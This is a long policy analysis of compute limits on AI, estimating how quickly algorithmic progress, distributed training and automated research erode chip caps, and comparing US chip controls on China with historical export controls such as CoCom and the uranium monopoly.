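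Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer. It was about 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, the size of a large training run in 2023, gives a factor of 352. On this account, developers got most of their gains by using the transformer, an old invention, at ever larger scale.

The extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, and the experiments did not test better data. The finding is also less reassuring about small clusters than it may seem, because sixteen H100s can perform more than 10²³ FLOP in a year, enough to gain the transformer's full advantage. Their owner would still miss any future method that pays off only at a larger scale.

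Inventing a method can take far less compute than exploiting it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 inventions behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have made about half of them. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

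Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the typical new method will take about 1,000 H100s in 2028, so a strict limit would hinder research more than it would have in the past. But researchers short of chips would also start looking for methods that need fewer.

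### How long sixteen chips stay harmless

In a year at 40% utilisation, the 16 unmonitored H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow could perform:

16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The owner of the 16 chips then falls short by a factor of 500, and better methods close the gap after:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

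The table also shows the result for a model that takes 10²⁸ FLOP, and the time a government would gain by allowing only eight chips.

| Yearly factor | Years if the model needs 10²⁶ FLOP | Years if it needs 10²⁸ FLOP | Gain from halving the chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 27 | 21 months |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 8 months |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4 months |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2 months |

Slowing research prolongs a restriction far more than tightening the chip limit does. If a research ban cut the yearly factor from 3 to 1.5, the restriction would last almost ten years longer. Halving the number of chips at a factor of 3 would add only eight months, and an owner could cancel that by training for two years instead of one.

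Fifteen years is optimistic because progress is uneven. A single discovery that cut the compute required 7.2-fold, as the transformer may have done, would shorten that estimate by almost five years.

The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for monitored sites weakens in the same way. It leaves a hundredfold gap, which closes in 4.2 years at a factor of 3 per year. A government could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would forbid more models that are harmless.

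The least certain number in this calculation is the 10²⁶, because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody can say what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how many untracked chips are too many, so governments may not know they have passed such a point until afterwards. Barnett concludes that they should act early. That argument could justify almost any restriction at any time, so governments also need to weigh each restriction's drawbacks. The argument is convincing for measures with few drawbacks, such as tracking chips, but much less so for an immediate halt.

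### Joining small clusters together

Distributed training uses chips at several sites for a single training run. Ordinary methods don't work over long distances, because the chips have to exchange results every few seconds and sending a large model's weights can take hours. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents. The training used about a trillion pieces of text, which works out at 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times what Scher and colleagues would allow without approval.

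A group of 500 clusters, each with 16 H100s, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if slow connections between the clusters caused no delay. The chips would cost about $250 million. Fifty clusters would cost $25 million and could do a tenth as much computation in that time. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, they would close that gap in about two years. Slow connections would raise these costs, but a state or a rich company could still afford them.

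Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since each site needs enough to hold the model it is training. Governments could also permit only smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a competent group might disguise it. Intelligence agencies have a better chance of finding distributed training than one small cluster, because distributed training requires many sites and people. They would have the most trouble finding sites run by a government.

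### Running a model for longer

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first models trained to reason at length improved as much on some tests as they would have with ten times the training compute, though each answer cost more. In the example above, a tenfold gain would shorten the 5.7 years by about two years.

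Barnett points out that if dangerous tasks take a lot of inference, only large monitored sites will be able to do them. Scher expects the cost of inference to be a weak barrier, and cites a test in which language models found working ways to break into software for about $24 each.

Once someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the calculation in years no longer matters, because the 16 chips only have to run the model, not train it. Keeping the weights private only partly solves the problem. Training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer that deleted the model could not prove the deletion to a rival government. Barnett therefore wants restrictions to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. The definition of a dangerous model is broad and includes models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor.

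### When AI improves the methods

AI that does AI research could raise the yearly factor. Researchers describe this with a number, *r*, defined so that training becomes 2^*r* times as efficient each time the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, better AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find, and progress accelerates without more chips. Some published estimates of *r* are above 1 and others are below it.

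Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that limits on hardware could then become irrelevant. Ho now considers this less likely, because many gains seem to depend on larger training runs, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would make training 100,000 times as efficient within a year. At a steady rate, that would close the 500-fold gap in six and a half months.

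A shortage of data might slow such an acceleration, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the shortage would not stop it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

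### What piles up during a pause

Some critics use the overhang argument against a pause. They argue that chips and methods would accumulate while developers could not use them, so progress would jump when the pause ended and AI would be more dangerous in the end.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* shows that an overhang depends on two conditions. The restriction must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and they must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. A government can avoid a sudden end by raising the limit gradually.

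After a restriction ends, developers would probably catch up only partly, because they learn from each training run how to manage a larger one, and income from new models pays for the next. AI Impacts looked for past cases of such catch-up, known as overhang, in a database with 135 entries and in 21 case studies. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* reports that overhang is uncommon, with land speed records as a partial example. It could still happen in AI, since few other technologies improve so directly with more spending on a single input.

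The size of the jump depends on what the government stopped. If training stopped for three years while the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would then have about 18 times as much compute as before. If methods also improved threefold a year, that would multiply the effect of that compute by 27. If the government also halted chip production, only the gain from methods would remain.

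| After three years without large training runs | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production continues | 475 times | 59 times |
| Chip production stops | 27 times | 3.4 times |

At recent rates, the compute used for the largest runs grows fivefold a year and methods improve about threefold, for a combined gain of about 15-fold a year. At this rate, the largest jump in the table equals about 2.3 years of progress, and the smallest about five months.

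If only chip production were halted, developers could keep training on the chips they have, so no unused stock would build up. When the halt ended, fabs would have to restart and new chips would arrive gradually. Sastry and colleagues mention a milder option, an annual limit on how much AI compute manufacturers may produce, but warn that it would raise prices for users who already struggle to afford compute. A production halt could still leave some overhang. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough compute to use them. Such algorithms could accumulate during the halt and become useful as new chips arrived.

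A jump is also not always worse than steady progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. This is because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time with each dangerous model before building the next. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company is using a more dangerous model while it waits.

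This result assumes that moving twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous, which people who worry about overhang would dispute. In Gan's model, the pause does far more good if the company gives the freed compute to safety research. The chance of catastrophe then falls by 21 to 68 percentage points across ten versions of how that research might work. These figures are based on judgement rather than measurement, but they are a reason for a government to decide, before it begins a pause, what developers should do during it.

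## What earlier export controls on strategic goods achieved

Estimates of how long a compute limit will last depend on guesses about future training methods. History offers another kind of evidence, because governments have tried to keep valuable technology from rivals since the seventeenth century. These efforts rarely stopped a determined rival for good. Several did delay rivals, though the sacrifices involved varied greatly.

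### British machines and the people who built them

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 that banned the export of machines or the emigration of skilled workers. An Irish act of 1785 set a fine of £500 and a year in prison for enticing a textile worker abroad, but only £200 and the loss of the equipment for exporting certain textile tools. The heavier penalty for enticing workers made sense at the time, because a machine could be useless without someone who knew how to assemble it. When a spinning mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed.

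But workers could carry their knowledge out of Britain. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded a builder of textile machines, and left for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery from memory in Rhode Island, 21 years after Arkwright patented it. French employers also recruited British workers, and sent some of them back to get newer machines and recruit colleagues.

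Smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Customs officers could seize only the pieces they found. Because these were worthless alone, the owners sometimes bought them back for almost nothing and then exported them. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* mentions insurance policies that covered the risk of discovery. Jeremy found in *Damming the Flood* (1977) that the restrictions became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting many machines until 1843.

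Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, contains an estimate of what the ban was achieving by August 1843, when William Gladstone asked the House of Commons to repeal it. Foreign manufacturers had once paid 50% more than British ones for machinery, because they depended on smugglers. By 1843 they paid 20–30% more for machines from Belgium. Transport and import duties would add 20–25% to the price of a legal British machine, so Gladstone reckoned that repeal would save foreigners 5–10%. Some opponents of repeal had themselves put machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the finished goods:

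5% × 5–10% = 0.25–0.5%

The ban therefore raised a foreign rival's costs by half a per cent at most. Meanwhile, Belgian machine makers exported machines worth an average of £146,000 a year, some to customers who would have preferred to buy in Britain. Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, complained that the ban sacrificed machine makers for the imagined benefit of machine users. Chip controls can divide the interests of chipmakers and AI developers in the same way.

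Gladstone wanted the ban repealed, so his figures may be skewed in favour of repeal. Charles Hindley, who opposed him, thought the government could have enforced the ban by making manufacturers list every machine they built. Supporters of chip registers now propose much the same thing.

Chips are far harder to copy than spinning machines. A good mechanic could reproduce a spinning frame after working with one, but an engineer who has taken an H100 apart still needs a chip factory to make another. Training methods are closer to the knowledge of spinning machines that Samuel Slater took from Britain to the United States, because a researcher can carry them abroad in memory.

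### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium around the world, for their own bombs and to keep it from others, above all the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, chaired the Trust. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for information about uranium deposits, and the Trust secured the whole output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* reports that Groves deposited only $37.5 million for the Trust between 1944 and 1947.

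By December 1945 the Combined Development Trust's member and partner countries controlled 97% of the uranium then being produced. But Groves pointed out in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945) that complete control was impossible, because a country that looked ten years ahead and ignored cost could also mine large deposits of low-grade ore. The Trust's countries had only 35% of those deposits, and the rest were in Russia and Argentina.

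Stalin was willing to ignore cost. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that in spring 1945 the Soviet secret police, who used prisoners in the uranium mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore. The Red Army then occupied the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia, which the Historical Association describes as the only known uranium source outside Western control. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium from Jáchymov, East Germany and new mines at home. It tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949.

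Gordin concludes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Western monopoly on uranium significantly hampered the Soviet atomic bomb project. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project's scientific work, reportedly thought that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year, so a tighter blockade might have delayed the project by at least that long. Uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments looked for it.

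Knowing about the uranium monopoly led people to overestimate how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that a secret Soviet programme would probably take 15 to 20 years. Physicists such as Leo Szilard, who knew less about the uranium supply, guessed five or six, which was closer. Groves had correctly identified the obstacles but underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to overcome them.

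The same mistake is possible with chips. TSMC's share of today's production does not show how many chips China could make if its government ignored cost. But a country in an AI race needs more and better chips every year, so it cannot get around the restriction by obtaining one large supply, whereas a bomb programme needs only a limited amount of uranium. Groves took 100 tons of uranium and thorium as a practical minimum.

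### CoCom and the copied IBM computers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the forerunner of the Wassenaar Arrangement. From 1949 to 1994 its members, eventually 17 countries, agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. According to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, no treaty bound them, and the committee, which had only 14 staff in the 1980s, could not impose sanctions. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that only the United States controlled its goods after the first export.

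In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union decided to build a family of computers, called Ryad, with its allies. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes Ryad as effectively a reverse-engineered version of IBM's System/360. According to Time, Soviet agents had apparently taken one of these IBM machines from West Germany in the late 1960s. But the CIA judged that IBM's technical documents, many of them openly available, helped the designers more than the hardware did.

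Copying IBM's architecture was supposed to save the Soviet bloc time and money and let it use existing Western software. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project at least three years behind schedule. In the mid-1970s the bloc's general-purpose computers were about seven years behind Western ones. The CIA expected that gap to grow, because the bloc's designers had committed to IBM's architecture and had to keep following IBM.

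The CIA estimated in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) that the Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks. It lagged even further in quantity. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Little of this lag can be clearly attributed to CoCom. The CIA blamed central planning, production quotas, secrecy between institutes and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information. Even legally purchased technology could do little good. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a factory it had built in Yerevan to make a type of magnetic memory, with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the factory produced fewer than 8 million bits, under 5% of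 what it could have made, because Soviet metals were poor. Ministries also bid against each other for smuggled machines. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

Marks (2023) argues in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that the CoCom controls played a critical role in the West's victory, though the Soviet bloc's self-imposed isolation from Western trade helped the controls a great deal. The Soviet Union would probably have been behind in computing without CoCom. But the CIA thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how could close particular gaps, at least for a while, so restricting access to them made it harder to catch up quickly.

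The most notorious violation required little more than false paperwork. CoCom banned exports of machine tools that could cut along three or more axes at once. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold four nine-axis machines to a Soviet trade organisation for $17.4 million and told Japanese officials that the machines were a permitted model. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, where they could shape smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers. By one account, the West learned of the sale when an employee of a Japanese trading company informed CoCom.

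Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be much use. Some Soviet submarines had also become quieter before the machines arrived. *Export Controls*, a critical article, cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the controls cost American companies $9.3 billion a year.

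China is a much stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. Its companies sell computers and phones worldwide and use the revenue to develop better ones, and it has recruited engineers from ASML and TSMC. It can also retaliate by withholding rare earths. But the machines that make advanced chips are far harder to copy than a 1964 IBM computer.

### The American limit on powerful computers

After the Cold War, the United States continued to restrict powerful computers, which scientists could use to design nuclear weapons and missiles. It measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. The limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose repeatedly:

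| Date | Limit above which exporters needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 95-fold increase in six years, or slightly more than a doubling each year. Ordinary machines were improving so fast that in 1999 Apple boasted in an advertisement that its new desktop computer fell under the controls. Buyers could also connect many permitted machines into a cluster, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers.

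*Building on the Basics* (1995), by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, had established that officials could not effectively control some of these machines. According to a summary by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the study found that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would cost too much, become less and less effective and damage the credibility of export controls.

In its 1998 testimony *Export Controls*, GAO doubted that the technology was already beyond the reach of controls. It found little foreign competition, and American companies reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the restricted countries. It also concluded that those countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. The government may therefore have raised the limit sooner than it had to, although the later increases would have been hard to avoid.

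Enforcement had weakened too. In 1996 the US government left exporters to judge whether a buyer was military, and the following year exporters shipped several powerful computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. Congress then made exporters give notice of such sales, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*.

A second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three conditions for such controls. Some important military problem must require powerful computers, a hostile country must be capable of working on it, and the computers must have features that make control possible. In 2000 GAO complained that the government had never clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. Without such a statement,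 nobody could tell when the limit had become too high. Many weapons calculations need a fixed amount of computing, so once ordinary machines could do them, keeping faster machines from China achieved much less.

### Centrifuges for Pakistan

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven countries that sold nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, then began to meet in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978 and now has 48 members.

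Pakistan got round export controls on nuclear equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium in centrifuges. He left in 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Export lists covered complete centrifuges better than their parts, so Pakistan bought steel tubes in the Netherlands, vacuum equipment in Switzerland and electronics in Britain. Britain tightened its rules after a member of parliament asked about the electronics in 1978, but by then Pakistan had received some and was learning to make its own. Pakistan could produce weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

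Suppliers had more success with plutonium. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting it from used reactor fuel but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure, and Pakistan did not start its own reactor for producing weapons plutonium until 1998. Libya later bought centrifuge parts and bomb designs from Khan's network but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003, so money and parts were not enough without skilled people.

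These controls lost suppliers few sales, because uranium centrifuges have few legitimate buyers. Members later added many parts and dual-use machines to their lists, which made Khan's route harder to repeat. But Pakistan needed only a few thousand centrifuges based on designs from the early 1970s, and it did not have to keep up with Urenco. A hidden AI project could also succeed without keeping up with the leaders, but a country racing to build the best models would have to match them.

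### Satellites without American parts

Two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and the satellites' manufacturers helped investigate. Many in Congress concluded that the companies had given China knowledge that would improve its missiles. Congress put all commercial satellites and their parts under the State Department's rules for munitions from March 1999. American companies then needed permission even to discuss detailed technical matters with a French customer.

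European manufacturers used the American controls as a selling point. In 2005 a Chinese rocket launched a French-built satellite that its maker advertised as free of controlled American parts. American officials later found that some satellites advertised this way did contain such parts. Estimates of market share depend on what they count, but the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to less than half within a decade. A slump in telecommunications and mergers among European companies contributed, so the controls cannot explain the whole decline.

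The controls kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, but they did not stop those rockets from becoming reliable. Congress relaxed the rules for most countries in 2013 and kept them for China.

Much of the commercial damage came from applying the rules to allies, which gave them a reason to avoid American parts even though they had no plans to help China. The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 gave Switzerland and other friendly countries a similar reason by setting quotas on the AI chips they could buy. For at least the next several years, though, foreign companies would find it much harder to replace TSMC and ASML than they did to replace American satellite parts.

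### What the successes had in common

Five conditions seem likely to help a control succeed: few suppliers, agreement among them, slow technical change, a small civilian market and a modest aim. The ratings below are judgements.

| Case | Few suppliers? | Agreement? | Slow change? | Small civilian market? | Modest aim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machines | At first | No: Britain acted alone | No | No | No: to keep whole industries at home | Rivals learned to build their own |
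| Uranium | Yes for working mines, no for ore in the ground | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: to stop a great power | Some delay, but a Soviet bomb within about four years |
| CoCom and computers | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes: to keep a lead | The lead lasted, mostly for Soviet reasons |
| Computers in the 1990s | Yes for the fastest, no for their components | Partly | No | No | Unclear | The limit rose 95-fold in six years |
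| Nuclear suppliers and Pakistan | Yes for whole centrifuges, less so for parts | Partly, and better later | Yes | Yes | Partly: to delay and deter | Uranium for bombs in about ten years, plutonium much later |
| Satellites | No | No | Partly | No | Yes: to deny China technical help | Little effect on Chinese rockets, and lost sales |
| AI chips | Yes, especially for machines and fabs | Partly | No | No | Depends on the government | Still open |

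Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they suggest that a modest aim can largely make up for not meeting other conditions. The uranium monopoly met more of the other conditions than CoCom did, but it had a harder aim. It had to stop a dictator from getting one thing even once, while CoCom only had to keep the Soviet Union behind.

Earlier export controls also show that fast technical change can make such controls more or less effective. It kept the makers of Ryad computers behind, because IBM had released newer machines by the time they finished a copy. But in the 1990s it gave ordinary desktop computers the power of earlier supercomputers. Chip controls meant to preserve a lead resemble the Ryad case, while those meant to keep everyone from gaining a fixed capability resemble the supercomputer case.

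The main advantage of controls on AI chips is the small number of suppliers. No earlier case had a chokepoint as narrow as ASML's. Agreement among the supplying countries is weaker, judging by the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act. The most serious disadvantage is the large civilian market. Uranium had few civilian buyers in 1944, so the Combined Development Trust could buy up supplies without ruining an industry. Companies around the world want AI chips, so every supplier has a reason to lobby for exceptions, and Chinese rivals have customers they can grow by serving.

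In all six cases, the countries that imposed the controls let their own companies and armies keep the technology, so none is a precedent for slowing everyone.

### The restrictions nobody remembers

Famous cases may give the wrong impression of how often restriction works. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate technological restraint because weapons that exist are easier to remember than proposals nobody built. For example, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium plant in 1976 after the United States threatened their alliance and South Korea's nuclear supplies, but far fewer people know about this than about Khan.

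The distortion could be large. Suppose controls stop 80 of 100 attempts to obtain a technology. Historians hear about all 20 successful attempts, because each ends in a weapon or a scandal, but about only ten of the 80 failures. They would conclude from these 30 cases that controls work a third of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

The record can also make controls look more effective than they were. If nobody had reported the Toshiba sale, officials might still count the ban on those machine tools as a success. When a rival fails for its own reasons, as Soviet computing largely did, people tend to give the controls some of the credit.

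One way to assess export controls is to list attempts to acquire a technology and find out how each ended. Maas does this for nuclear weapons and counts roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Export controls were only one reason, as some governments gained a powerful ally, lost interest or were replaced. The list is good evidence that states often stop short of a weapon they could pursue, but weaker evidence that denying them supplies stops them.

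Many of Maas's other examples also involve states restraining themselves. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Such cases resemble a worldwide halt on AI more than any export control does, because the states gave up something they could have had.

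Maas does not think past cases of restraint make restraint in AI likely. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned no money during development, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Public dislike of AI may be growing, judging by November's votes against data centres. But many companies and governments are developing AI at once, and the companies can sell each new model while they work on the next.

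## Measuring what the chip controls have done since 2022

Measuring the effect of the American chip controls means comparing Chinese AI today with what it would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule. Spending on AI then rose almost everywhere, which pushed Chinese developers forward just as the controls began to hold them back. There is also no similar country without controls to compare China with.

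CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI, not semiconductors themselves. By that standard, a fall in Chinese chip imports counts as success only if Chinese models are worse, later or scarcer as a result.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a figure of about 10%, based instead on customs records and Chinese production. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an older Epoch AI figure of 15%.

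Rented compute is the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is only a ceiling, based on how much compute American cloud companies could have left after supplying American AI developers. The table adds rented compute to the compute Chinese companies own and to Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute.

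| What is included | H100-equivalents | Share of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own | 1.0 million | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.7 million | 8% |
| The same, plus the lowest estimate of rented chips | 2.3 million | 12% |
| The same, plus the highest estimate of rented chips | 10.7 million | 53% |

The true share is probably much closer to 12% than to 53%, but no public data can confirm this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the US government can't know either unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

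A rough estimate of what China would have had without controls can start from Nvidia's sales. In November 2023 the company said that China and other newly restricted places had provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue in recent quarters. If China had kept that share of the world's AI compute, instead of 10%, it would now have 2 to 2.5 times as much. When the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, this is equivalent to:

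12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 9 months of growth

12 × ln(2.5) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 12 months of growth

This probably overstates the loss. To keep their share, Chinese companies would have had to match the American spending boom, and they had less money. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out much of Chinese state spending. Chinese companies also replaced some of the missing chips by renting chips abroad. The controls still very likely deprived China of a large part of the compute it would have had, but the loss could be well below half.

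### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. On this index, the best Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together:

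probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converts the results to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only two months behind. They differ from CAISI's figure because the two used different tests. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics competition, but V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's figure is more convincing because it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, although CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer.

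The same thing happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American ones in web design tests. That month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading models at hacking tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the two countries has almost closed, but warns that the tests are becoming too easy for the models. When two models approach full marks, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one is much better at harder work.

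Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since July. On another index, K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

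These tests put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind in 2026, and the gap has not grown since 2023. This is only limited evidence about the controls' effect. Epoch AI's series starts after the controls began, so it has no earlier gap for comparison. Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a rival's training run, which hides some of the effect of a shortage. A seven-month gap also means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

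### The size of training runs

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and Moonshot released Kimi K2 within days of each other. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each piece of text, and it trained on 15.5 trillion pieces:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Grok 4 used about 170 times as much training compute as Moonshot's model. A difference this large suggests that Moonshot was short of compute, but it doesn't prove it, since a company may also train a small model because small models are cheap to run. Companies still publish the total number of weights, but that is a poor substitute for a compute figure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, will have roughly three trillion weights. That doesn't reveal the size of the training run, because the number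 of weights in use at once and the amount of data matter as much.

### What Chinese developers report

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia's. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

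Reports of delays increased in November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but the new American limits on renting chips could push it into 2027, according to a person cited by The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent also announced a delay to its next model and that Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028.

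The new rule can't have caused much of this yet, since existing data centres have until February 2027 to get licences. Part of Z.AI's delay came from American companies' better defences against distillation. Developers may also exaggerate a shortage to excuse a late model, or hide one by praising domestic chips to win Beijing's favour. DeepSeek's admission about V3.2 is more credible than most, because it appeared in a technical report and made the company's product look worse.

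### Prices

If the controls work, a restricted chip should cost more in China than elsewhere. In 2024, smuggled chips carried only a small premium. That September, the Financial Times found that small Chinese cloud companies rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. But A100s were already old, and a country can have too many old chips in small data centres and still lack the large modern clusters that leading developers need.

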